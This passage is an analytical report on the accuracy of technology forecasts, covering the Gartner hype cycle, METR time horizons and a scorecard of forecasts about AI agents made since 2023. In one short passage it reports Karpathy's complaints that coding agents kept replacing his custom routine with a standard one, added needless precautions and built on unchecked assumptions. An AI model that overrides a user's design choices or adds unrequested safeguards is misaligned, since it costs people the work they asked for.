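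The calculation extends METR's curve well beyond the success rates METR measures, so it could be badly off. It does show how an exponentially growing horizon can accompany a slow, steady gain in reliability. Agents would need several more nines of reliability to handle payments or prescriptions unsupervised. At OpenAI in October, agents still failed more than half of the research tasks lasting two to four hours, so on that kind of work they had not yet reached 90% reliability, the first nine.

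Many jobs don't need near-perfect reliability. Programmers can test and undo an agent's changes, so an agent that fails one time in five can still be worth using. Self-driving cars needed to be far more reliable because a passenger cannot undo a collision. Agents should therefore spread first where people can check and reverse their work. Changing habits is easier for individuals, who type requests to an agent much as they would to a chatbot, than for firms that have to reorganise their work.

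### How much six cases can prove

Six cases are too few to estimate a base rate, and people remember these six because of how they turned out. Japan's project is famous because it frightened the United States and then fell short of expectations, and the smartphone is famous because it succeeded. People tend to forget forecasts that came half true and made no difference. A different six could easily have included four successes.

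The explanations may also reflect hindsight bias. Every technology that failed lacked something, so a historian who looks for a missing prerequisite will always find one. McCarthy's review is the strongest evidence against this worry because it is the only explanation written before the result was known.

Some of these sources also had a stake in what they were assessing. Nwana and Ndumu were promoting their own toolkit for building agents, which they considered a better answer to real problems than the academic work they criticised. Karpathy, who assesses Waymo, is a former Tesla manager and still prefers Tesla's approach. Waymo's crash figures come from the company itself.

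The failures are also not independent. The Fifth Generation, the agents of the 1990s and the chatbots of 2016 all needed software that understood ordinary language, so they are closer to one failure than three. Now that such software exists, their record is weaker evidence about whether agents will work than it seems, and stronger evidence about forecasters, who three times set out to build the next phase of computing before anyone had solved the language problem.

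## How accurate are technology forecasts, and does the hype cycle help?

Studies that scored large sets of technology forecasts report success rates from 14% to 89%, and much of that spread comes from differences in their scoring rules. They consistently found that forecasts about computing came true more often than forecasts about other technologies. Gartner's hype cycle, a chart on which expectations of a technology peak, collapse and partly recover, has a weaker record. By one estimate, only about a fifth of technologies follow its curve.

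### Three studies with three scoring rules

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. A panel convened for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications were right. Albright attributes this to computers already becoming cheaper and more capable in 1967, which let forecasters extend the trend. If "very likely" means a chance of at least 80%, Kahn and Wiener were far too confident about the other fields.

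*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter rule. Each forecast had to name a year, and the event had to happen within a margin of that year equal to 30% of the time between the forecast and its date. For example, a forecast made in 2023 for 2033 would succeed if the event came between 2030 and 2036. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though longer forecasts get a wider window (12 years for a 20-year forecast).

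By this rule, Sergey Brin's five-year forecast for self-driving cars failed because it had not come true when its window closed in March 2019. Mary Meeker's mobile internet forecast passed, though by StatCounter's count it came true in the last month of its window.

Of the nine forecast attributes Fye and colleagues tested, only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), which summarises the underlying project for the US Defense Department, reports that extending measured trends predicted dates better than collecting opinions. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters predicted dates that were too late as often as too early. Most of the famous forecasts in the previous section gave dates that were too early, but they are not a representative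 sample.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much better result for forecasts with very long horizons. The study used 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, from sources that included a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored them from 0 to 1, with partial credit for forecasts that were half right. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had fully tested the predicted system, offered it for sale, or used it, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about physical effects, such as guns and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

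| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 from one book | Up to 33 | A panel rates the forecast good and timely | Under 50%, but about 80% in computing and communications |
| Fye and colleagues | Forecasts that name a year | Up to 10 | The event comes within 30% of the horizon | About 38% |
| Fye and colleagues | Forecasts that name a year | 11 or more | The same | 14% |
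| Kott and Perconti | 81 from five sources | 20 to 30 | The technology is ready somewhere by 2020 | 76% |

Fye and colleagues penalise a forecast if the technology arrives much earlier than predicted. Kott and Perconti don't, so they could give full marks to a forecast that a weapon would appear in 2020 even if it appeared in 1999.

Kott and Perconti's data support at least four accuracy figures. If only scores above one half count as correct, 73% of the forecasts were right, and including scores of exactly one half raises this to 81%. The average score is 76%. If a forecast only has to point to a line of research that was still active and promising, the figure is 89%. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, later gave the result as "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined".

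A 2023 forecast that agents would be carrying out people's everyday tasks by 2026 would be true under Kott and Perconti's rule, because companies sell such agents. TechCast, another service they describe, forecasts when 30% of potential users in industrialised countries will have adopted a technology. By that standard the 2023 forecast would probably be false, since fewer than 1% of people on OpenAI's personal plans were using Codex in June 2026. Kott and Perconti prefer to judge by readiness because an army may not buy a weapon until it needs one. That makes sense for weapons, but the dispute about agents is largely about how much people use them.

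### How hindsight flatters forecasters

Kott and Perconti left out forecasts that were too vague to assess or had no clear date. They had little choice, but this removed many of the careless forecasters from the sample. They also rewrote statements such as "it is possible that technology X would become available" as definite predictions. A forecaster who called ten things possible would therefore score 70% if seven of them happened, without ever having said which seven to expect.

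The study also leaves out technologies that arrived but that none of its forecasts predicted. Suppose a forecaster names ten technologies and eight arrive, along with 20 others he never mentioned. He scores 80%, but he foresaw only eight of the 28 that arrived, or 29%. Kott and Perconti consider such omissions just as serious as false predictions, because an enemy might have a weapon that nobody foresaw. Checking Kai-Fu Lee's four waves one by one would likewise overstate his accuracy, because they left out generative AI.

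Luke Muehlhauser looked for lessons in these studies for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. In an earlier note for the same organization, he had judged Albright's scoring method reasonable. But in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that we can learn little from the record about how well people can forecast ten or more years ahead.

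Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The early internet could make this true in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Others are precise enough, such as a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. But the statistics needed to check even a precise forecast may no longer exist when it comes due.

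Muehlhauser also objects that forecasters rarely state how confident they are. Getting half of one's predictions right is a poor result for someone who was 90% sure of each, but a good one for someone who was 50% sure. The studies also don't show how hard the questions were, and anyone can build a perfect record with easy ones, such as whether the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. Most of the forecasters also had little reason to be accurate, because nobody had planned to check.

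Open Philanthropy paid Fye's former team to do a new study of long-range forecasts, and Muehlhauser found its results hard to learn from too, partly for the same reasons. Optimists and pessimists about long-range forecasting both argue from lists of examples, and he thinks the studies so far cannot settle which of them is right.

### What a forecasting tournament found

A tournament avoids several of these problems because the organisers write the questions and deadlines in advance and the participants commit to probabilities. Between June and October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast risks to humanity and related developments. Some were experts in the subject and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

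By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Subject | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
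| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The olympiad result surprised the forecasters most. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. On this question the experts would score 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95.

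Across all 38 questions, however, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

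The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Simple rules do well on such questions but would do badly at predicting a sudden jump. Still, the findings of Albright, Fye's project and the tournament all support extending a measured trend over relying on expert judgement. METR's time horizon provides such a trend for agents' capability. Nobody has a comparable series for how much work people delegate to agents, which would be better evidence of whether the main use is changing.

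Forecasters, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. These technologies require expensive plants, whereas a new AI model can raise a test score as soon as its developer releases it. Forecasts about agents could be wrong in either direction, because agents' test scores can rise quickly while firms are slow to reorganise. Two climate questions are weak evidence for a general rule, though.

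An earlier contest had similar results for AI. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, and AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated the scores. In the second year, machine-learning researchers had corrected much of their error, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress. A good record of forecasting elections and wars may therefore be a poor qualification for forecasting AI, at least for benchmark scores. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt himself and the crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus.

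A good short-term record is also little help in deciding whom to believe on longer-term questions. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

### The hype cycle's five stages

Gartner's hype cycle offers something the tournaments do not, a single curve that is supposed to fit almost any technology. Gartner published the first one in 1995. The vertical axis measures expectations and the horizontal axis relates them to the technology's proven value over time, according to Gartner. A technology moves along the curve through five stages, which Gartner defines roughly as follows:

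1. Innovation Trigger: a possible breakthrough attracts publicity, often before anyone has a usable product.
2. Peak of Inflated Expectations: the press reports early successes, often alongside many failures.
3. Trough of Disillusionment: interest falls as trials disappoint. Some producers fail, and investment continues only if the survivors improve their products.
4. Slope of Enlightenment: companies learn where the technology is useful, and better versions come out.
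5. Plateau of Productivity: mainstream adoption takes off.

Gartner says the hype cycle shows "how a technology or application will evolve over time", which makes it a forecast as well as a description, but its timing is imprecise. Gartner now says a technology often takes three to five years to move through the cycle. But its analyst Mark Raskino said in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* that a cycle can last from 10 to 30 years. Generative AI first appeared on Gartner's chart of emerging technologies in 2020, so it would have reached the plateau by 2025 under the first estimate and would reach it between 2030 and 2050 under the second.

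Raskino said that Gartner uses share prices, media mentions and clients' enquiries to decide where a technology belongs on the hype cycle. These are signs of confidence in a technology, so the chart is better evidence of how buyers and investors feel about it than of what it can do.

### Generative AI and agents on the chart

On 17 August 2023, Gartner announced that generative AI was at the peak of its chart for revenue and sales technology, according to a post titled *the AI bubble, again* on the Humanist Discussion Group, a scholarly mailing list. Suleyman's interview appeared four weeks later.

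BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) reported that Gartner had moved generative AI past the peak on its chart of emerging technologies by August 2024. Fortune (2024) linked the move to a sharp fall in share prices and to companies that could not use the technology because they worried about accuracy, liability and security.

Gartner's 2025 chart for AI put generative AI in the trough. BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025) explained that the average company had spent about $1.9 million on generative AI in the previous year, but fewer than 30% of AI leaders thought their chief executives were satisfied with the results. This reason has little to do with the number of users. Agents had reached the peak by then, according to TMCnet's *Gartner’s 2025 AI Hype Cycle Marks Shift from Flash to Function*. They are still at the peak on Gartner's 2026 chart for agentic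 AI, and Gartner adds that most deployments remain narrow.

| Year | Generative AI | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First appears on the chart of emerging technologies | – |
| 2023 | At the peak | – |
| 2024 | Past the peak | – |
| 2025 | In the trough | At the peak |
| 2026 | In the trough | At the peak |

The 2026 entry for generative AI comes from Gartner's spending forecast. TechCentral.ie's *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026* reports Gartner's view that generative AI will clearly be in the trough that year. Gartner's (2026) summary of its newest AI chart, published on 1 October, names no stage for generative AI. According to the summary, concerns have moved from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and earn back their cost. Gartner reserves the full charts for paying clients. It also makes a separate chart for generative AI, and Chi-gyu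 Hwang wrote in Digital Today that none of the 30 technologies on the 2026 version had reached the plateau.

A technology's position also depends on what Gartner calls it. Gartner produces more than 130 charts a year, covering over 1,900 innovations, according to its *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI*. In September 2026 its Japanese branch published a chart for cloud computing and AI that put agentic AI, physical AI and "frontier AI" at the peak. Frontier AI means the most advanced models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to ITmedia's *Newオンプレミス、RAG、SREはもう“幻滅期*. Because these are generative models, the same model can be in the trough as generative AI and at the peak as frontier AI, while an agent that runs on it is plotted separately.

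We would expect this if only the label were changing, but the chart cannot rule out other changes. Gartner Japan expects frontier AI to become the intelligence behind all AI services and agents, so its analysts don't expect agents to replace generative models.

Others place the same technologies differently from Gartner. In *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner's AI hype*, the software company Pragmatic Coders expected generative AI to be late in the trough in 2026 and to start climbing out in 2027. It thought agents were already sliding into the trough in August 2025, because the term was everywhere and people defined it differently. A year later, Gartner still had agents at the peak. Gartner has not published a threshold for leaving the peak, so neither company can prove the other wrong.

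### How many technologies follow the curve?

In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany checked the old hype cycle charts after noticing that apparently nobody else had. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016) reprints the start of his article, which describes the first chart, from 1995. Of the technologies on that chart, object-oriented programming is now so common that hardly anybody remarks on it, and emergent computing has disappeared from view. Speech recognition seemed nearly finished in 1995 but took decades longer. Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, said the charts' predictions had held up "not that well".

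*Worth Reading* (2020), a blog post by a networking specialist, lists some of Mullany's other conclusions: many technologies die, others progress unnoticed, and the charts missed major technologies even as they were becoming mainstream. Kott and Perconti warned about this last failure, which is especially likely in a chart of technologies that analysts already find exciting.

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) reached a similar result in an academic test the same year, *The hype cycle model*. They looked for the peak, the disappointment and the recovery in Gartner's own technology databases and found that the data did not match Gartner's reports. They proposed keeping the idea that expectations can overshoot but dropping the requirement that every technology follow one curve.

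The Economist extended Mullany's work in August 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from excitement through despondency to widespread adoption. Many become widely used without any such drop. Of those that fall into the trough, about six in ten never recover.

As a base rate, this gives a technology in the trough a 40% chance of recovery. But generative AI is an unusual case. The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* reports that in May 2025, while company bosses were losing patience, about 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT, twice as many as in February. Gartner expects spending on generative AI models to grow by 117% in 2026, according to TechCentral.ie. Gartner defines the trough as a period when interest falls and some producers fail, which is hard to reconcile with spending that more than doubles in a year.

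Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez tested the placement directly in *Unveiling the Generative AI boom* (2026). They reasoned that if people had become disillusioned, investment, traffic and attention should have fallen, so they looked at venture capital, start-up creation, website traffic, Google searches and media coverage. Esade, the business school where Lopez-Lopez works, reports in *Has the AI hype peaked?* that media attention rose and fell but generative AI as a whole kept growing.

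They also suspect that traffic dipped between May and September 2023, around the time of Suleyman's forecast, because students were on holiday. Traffic recovered as companies released better models, so the dip was probably a poor reason to think that generative AI was fading.

Venture capital and website visits are weaker evidence against Gartner than they seem, because they reflect investors and the general public, while Gartner mostly hears from companies that buy technology. A finance director can be disappointed with a $1.9 million AI project even if her staff use a chatbot every day.

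### What "in the trough" tells a reader

Gartner's placement of generative AI in the trough suggests that many companies expected more from it than they got. It does not mean that people use it less or that another technology is replacing it. It also gives no date for a recovery, and The Economist's figures suggest that recovery is far from assured for a typical technology.

Gartner claims less certainty than many people who cite its hype cycle chart. In Gartner's talk *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, the speaker called the trough the place "where the work happens" and said that a technology "might" eventually reach the plateau. Gartner's website says that some innovations "fall off along the way", and that its publications are opinions and should not be taken as statements of fact. These caveats are honest, but they make the forecast almost impossible to refute, because it fits both technologies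 that recover and technologies that vanish.

Gartner recommends using the chart to decide when to adopt a technology. Clients willing to take risks can adopt early, more cautious ones can ask for a cost-benefit analysis first, and others can wait until someone else has profited from it. Gartner also intends the chart to keep clients from giving up on a technology too soon. A company that abandoned generative AI in August 2024 because the chart showed it heading for the trough would have made that mistake, since the agents at the peak a year later ran on the same kind of model.

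## How have forecasts about agents made since 2023 fared?

Forecasts of how agents would score on tests have been fairly accurate. Forecasts about what companies and the public would do have been much less accurate, and many are worded too vaguely to check. Programming changed faster than some experts expected. Andrej Karpathy, who said in October 2025 that agents did not work, had handed most of his own coding to them by December.

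The scorecard covers 13 forecasts from Mustafa Suleyman, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the consultancies Deloitte and Gartner, the scenario *AI 2027* and Karpathy. A criterion marked "supplied" is not the forecaster's own. "Too early" means the event happened later than forecast.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Resolution criterion | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
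| Suleyman, June 2023 | Within two years, an AI turns $100,000 into $1 million by running a business | Supplied: a public demonstration by June 2025 | Nobody announced one | Wrong |
| Suleyman, September 2023 | Interactive AI follows generative AI | None | Agents spread, but far more people still use chat | Too vague |
| Suleyman, October 2023 | Within two years, models start to use tools and send emails | Supplied: a product on sale does this | Several did | Right |
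| Deloitte, November 2024 | In 2025, 25% of companies using generative AI launch agent pilots | Stated | 38% of organisations were piloting agents | Right |
| Deloitte, November 2024 | In 2025, 25% of the same companies "deploy" agents | Stated | 11% of organisations had agents in production | Wrong |
| Altman, January 2025 | The first agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and change companies' output | Supplied: a visible change outside the AI industry that year | Visible in software, mainly in 2026 | Too early |
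| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Stated | 74.5% | Wrong |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reaches $18 billion in 2025 | Stated | About $20 billion | Right |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Personal-assistant agents appear in mid-2025 but struggle to win users | Supplied: on sale by September, used by a small minority | Both happened | Right |
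| Gartner, June 2025 | Companies cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 | Share and date stated, "project" undefined | No published count | Still open |
| Gartner, August 2025 | 40% of business applications include agents by the end of 2026 | Share and date stated, no list of applications | No published count | Still open |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents that work like an employee or intern take about ten years | Stated loosely | Agents write most of his code, but still need supervision | Still open |
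| Suleyman, December 2025 | Bloomberg's interviewer can buy Christmas presents through an agent in 2026 | Supplied: a product on sale can do it | Agents can shop online | Right |

Five of the nine forecasts with a clear verdict were right. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has a similar success rate over a longer period. It graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, for a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

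### Suleyman and Altman

Both of Suleyman's successful forecasts were very easy to fulfil, and the first was arguably already true when he made it. The deadline for his Christmas forecast is three weeks away, but the service he described already exists. OpenClaw, an agent that users connect to their own apps, can browse the web and shop online, as Ma (2026) reported in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*. If Suleyman meant that ordinary shoppers would do their Christmas shopping this way, he was almost certainly wrong.

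In a January 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Because he said only that this might happen, no outcome could prove the forecast wrong, so judging it requires a stricter version.

Agents did start doing paid work in 2025. By early September, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. But few companies outside software used agents regularly. Changes in companies' output became easier to see in 2026, as some firms began to build software with coding agents instead of buying it.

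Some sceptics treated 2025 as proof that the idea of AI agents had failed. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, concluded that nobody knew how to build the digital employees the industry had promised. Gary Marcus told him that language models could never deliver them, and that companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools".

Newport was right about 2025. Marcus's "never" is a much stronger claim, and the evidence since then has mostly gone against it. The time horizons METR measures have kept growing fast, and all the models in its series are language models. Marcus can still point to a trial in which Epoch AI tested agents on its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

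### Deloitte's two versions of one forecast

Deloitte published two versions of the same forecast in November 2024. In its report, it predicted that 25% of companies using generative AI would launch "agentic AI pilots or proofs of concept" in 2025, and 50% would by 2027. In its press release (Deloitte, 2024), it gave the same percentages for companies that would "deploy AI agents", which is a much stricter test than launching a pilot.

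Deloitte's later research confirms the first version and contradicts the second. EMARKETER's *Enterprise AI adoption lags as strategy gaps slow deployments* reports that 38% of technology leaders said their organisations were piloting agents and 11% had them in production. A separate Deloitte page reports that only 14% had a solution ready to deploy.

These percentages cover all the organisations surveyed, while the forecast covered only those that used generative AI. This difference is unlikely to make the press release correct. For 11% of all organisations to equal 25% of generative AI users, only 44% could have been using generative AI, which is implausibly low for companies whose technology leaders answer surveys about agents.

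Fisher and Pry's substitution curve, fitted to Gartner's deployment figures for mid-2025 and mid-2026, gives about 26% at the end of 2025. Deloitte's forecast of 25% was therefore either almost exactly right or more than twice too high, depending on the survey used.

The same curve passes 50% around the end of 2026, so the 2027 part of the forecast looks likely to come true among Gartner's respondents. Deloitte's newest survey, *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), can't be used to check this because it covered only organisations that were at least piloting agents. Of the 501 American managers surveyed, 15% worked in organisations that had scaled up systems in which several agents work together across departments.

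### Gartner's 40 percents

In June 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak risk controls. Its analyst Anushree Verma said most projects were early experiments "mostly driven by hype". Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually did.

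It is unclear which projects the forecast covers. If companies had 100 agent projects in mid-2025 and cancel 60 of them by the end of 2027, the forecast is right. But if they also start 200 more and cancel 30 of those, then counting the new projects, they will have cancelled 90 out of 300, or 30%, and the forecast is wrong. Fast adoption could therefore make it wrong even if companies cancel most of the early projects.

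The forecast that more than 40% of agent projects will be cancelled may also have been an easy one to make. When Deloitte predicted a rise in agent pilots, it noted that only 30% of generative AI pilots reached full production. If agent pilots do no better, and abandoned pilots count as cancelled projects, the share cancelled will be well above 40%.

However, companies are slow to cancel AI projects. IT-Online's *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (2026) reports that 13% of the 2,002 technology executives in Gartner's latest survey had gained significant value from AI, and that about one in five AI uses succeeds. Yet only 31% had rules for stopping a pilot before production, and only 17% had rules for dropping low-value AI already in use. Without such rules, a disappointing agent can stay in service for years and never count as cancelled.

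Two months after the cancellation forecast, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% at the time. Later in the same press release the figure is "up to 40%", a weaker forecast that even a 6% share would satisfy. The June release had also predicted that 33% of business applications would include agentic AI by 2028. The August forecast was therefore for a higher share much sooner, and on Fisher and Pry's curve it implies growth about twice as fast. Neither release explains the change, though Gartner may have had a broader category in mind in August.

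With less than a month to go, nobody seems to have measured the share of corporate applications that have agents. At the end of September, Exame's *Agentes de IA chegarão a 40% dos aplicativos corporativos* (2026) still presented the 40% as a forecast. The nearest figure in the article comes from Microsoft, which counted 15 times as many active agents in its Microsoft 365 office software as a year earlier, but that count could rise even if no more applications gained agents.

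Any measurement would also have to distinguish agents from assistants, which Gartner defines as features that depend on human input and do not operate independently. Gartner expected most business applications to have an assistant by the end of 2025. If the count relied on sellers' own descriptions, the forecast about agents would probably come true, but a strict inspection could give a much lower figure.

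Gartner has since made a third forecast with the same percentage. Exame's *40% das empresas podem desativar agentes de IA até 2027* (2026) reports that by 2027, 40% of companies may reduce the independence of autonomous agents or retire them because of control problems they discover in use. Exame notes that the percentage refers to companies, not agents, so a company with a thousand agents would count toward the 40% even if it reduced the independence of only one.

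### How *AI 2027* did on its first year

The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario describes step by step how AI might progress from unreliable assistants in 2025 to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, around the end of 2027. It makes many numerical predictions, so it is easier to score than most scenarios.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the first year of the *AI 2027* scenario with what had happened. For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning on pace and 0.5 meaning half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* appeared. In the scenario, companies reached $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached it in October. The increase took about six months instead of two,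 roughly a third of the predicted pace.

The project estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. It averaged by category because seven of its 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The project was assessing its own predictions, so its choice of the lowest figure counts in its favour.

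The largest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. The scenario forecast that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%.

The accuracy of the project's time-horizon forecast depends on which of its lines is used. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central projection from the project's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the line on the project's originally published graph, which contained a mistake. The central projection has the 80% horizon reaching about three working weeks by the end of 2026. That forecast will probably miss its date by a wide margin, because METR's November figure for GPT-6 Astra was about one working week at 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon.

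*AI 2027* may have done better on AI's contribution to AI research. It predicted that AI would make progress in AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In early 2026 the project judged that the actual speedup was behind this forecast, but METR's November estimates for Anthropic imply that AI's help alone had made progress there about 1.7 times as fast. METR used a different measure, an index of test scores at one company, but the prediction no longer looks far off.

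The scenario's account of agents has held up well. It described assistants that could order a burrito but "struggle to get widespread usage", and coding and research agents beginning to transform their professions "out of public focus". OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, and few people used it. Coding agents spread much faster, and the project thinks they may have been slightly more reliable than it expected.

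However, nobody had set a threshold for "widespread" in advance, and the people who made the predictions also graded them. The project was also wrong about competition. It expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later estimated a lead of zero to two months.

The forecasters kept changing their minds. By early 2026, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029. In November he expected superintelligence in 2027 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

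### Karpathy changes his mind, or his tools

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that agents able to do an employee's or intern's work were about ten years away. His estimate was intuitive, based on about 15 years of watching people make predictions about AI and a sense that the remaining problems were solvable but difficult. Fortune (2025) reported that he called his estimate "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions, which implies that others expected such agents within a year or two.

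Karpathy was drawing on more than a month of writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that carry out every step of building a simple version of ChatGPT. He found coding agents "not net useful" for it. He had written his own routine to keep eight graphics chips working in step, and the agents kept trying to bring back the standard one. They also added many precautions the program did not need.

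He preferred autocomplete, in which the programmer types the first few letters and the model finishes the line. He used agents for routine code and for rewriting one component in Rust, a language he knew less well. He had a working version of that component in another language and tests to check the result, so a mistake would show up quickly.

In November, Andrej Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, and in December the proportions reversed, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. On 26 December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer (Alberto, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*).

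In February Karpathy gave the example of a video analysis dashboard, which an agent built in 30 minutes from a plain English description, solving problems along the way. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports him saying that the job would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. Ma reports that he told a podcast in March 2026, "I don’t think I’ve typed like a line of code probably since December". He also had an agent named Dobby running the lights, heating and security system of his house.

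Karpathy attributed the change to better models that could stay on a task longer, and said they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". METR measured a much smaller step, with the longest 50% time horizon growing by about half between August and November 2025.

A modest improvement in agents' success rates can abruptly change a programmer's habits. Delegating a three-hour task that takes 100 minutes to explain and check saves time only if the agent succeeds more than 56% of the time. If the success rate rose from 50% to 65%, a programmer with many similar tasks would start delegating most of them at about the same time.

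Whether Karpathy was wrong depends on what he meant by an agent. Under the looser, technical definition that Willison prefers, agents had already arrived when Karpathy said they "just don't work," so he was wrong.

But he was talking about an employee or intern, and only some of the gaps he listed have closed. Agents have since caught up with people on OSWorld's simple computer tasks, but researchers still consider learning on the job a weakness of current systems.

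The January post in which Karpathy announced his change of habits also lists many complaints about agents. They made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, did not ask for clarification, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He compared their errors to those of "a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev" and advised people to "watch them like a hawk". Even a hasty junior developer is an employee, so by then his agents had come much closer to his own definition of an agent than he had expected in October.

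OpenAI said in September 2026 that its agents had met its own, lower standard for an intern. By that standard, his ten-year forecast was nine years too long. By Epoch AI's stricter standard for an employee, it could still prove right. Ten years seems to have been far too long for programming, but not yet for employees in general.

One programmer's experience is weak evidence about the average user, and Karpathy did not claim otherwise. In October 2026 he estimated that about 20 million people used the strongest models professionally in fields such as programming and mathematics, while one to two billion used free AI tools for simple research or writing, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. He said most professionals still saw "only a modest uplift". By then he had a conflict of interest, because he had joined Anthropic in May, five months after his habits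 changed, to lead a team that uses Claude to speed up the training of new models (The Decoder, *Prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy picks Anthropic over former home OpenAI*).

### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people for numerical forecasts that anyone could check a year later. The survey avoids the problem of choosing famous forecasts after the fact. Epoch AI analysed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

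The respondents expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less.

The last column of the table divides the forecast change by the actual change. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and a higher figure means the forecast change was too large.

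| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Expected change as a share of actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
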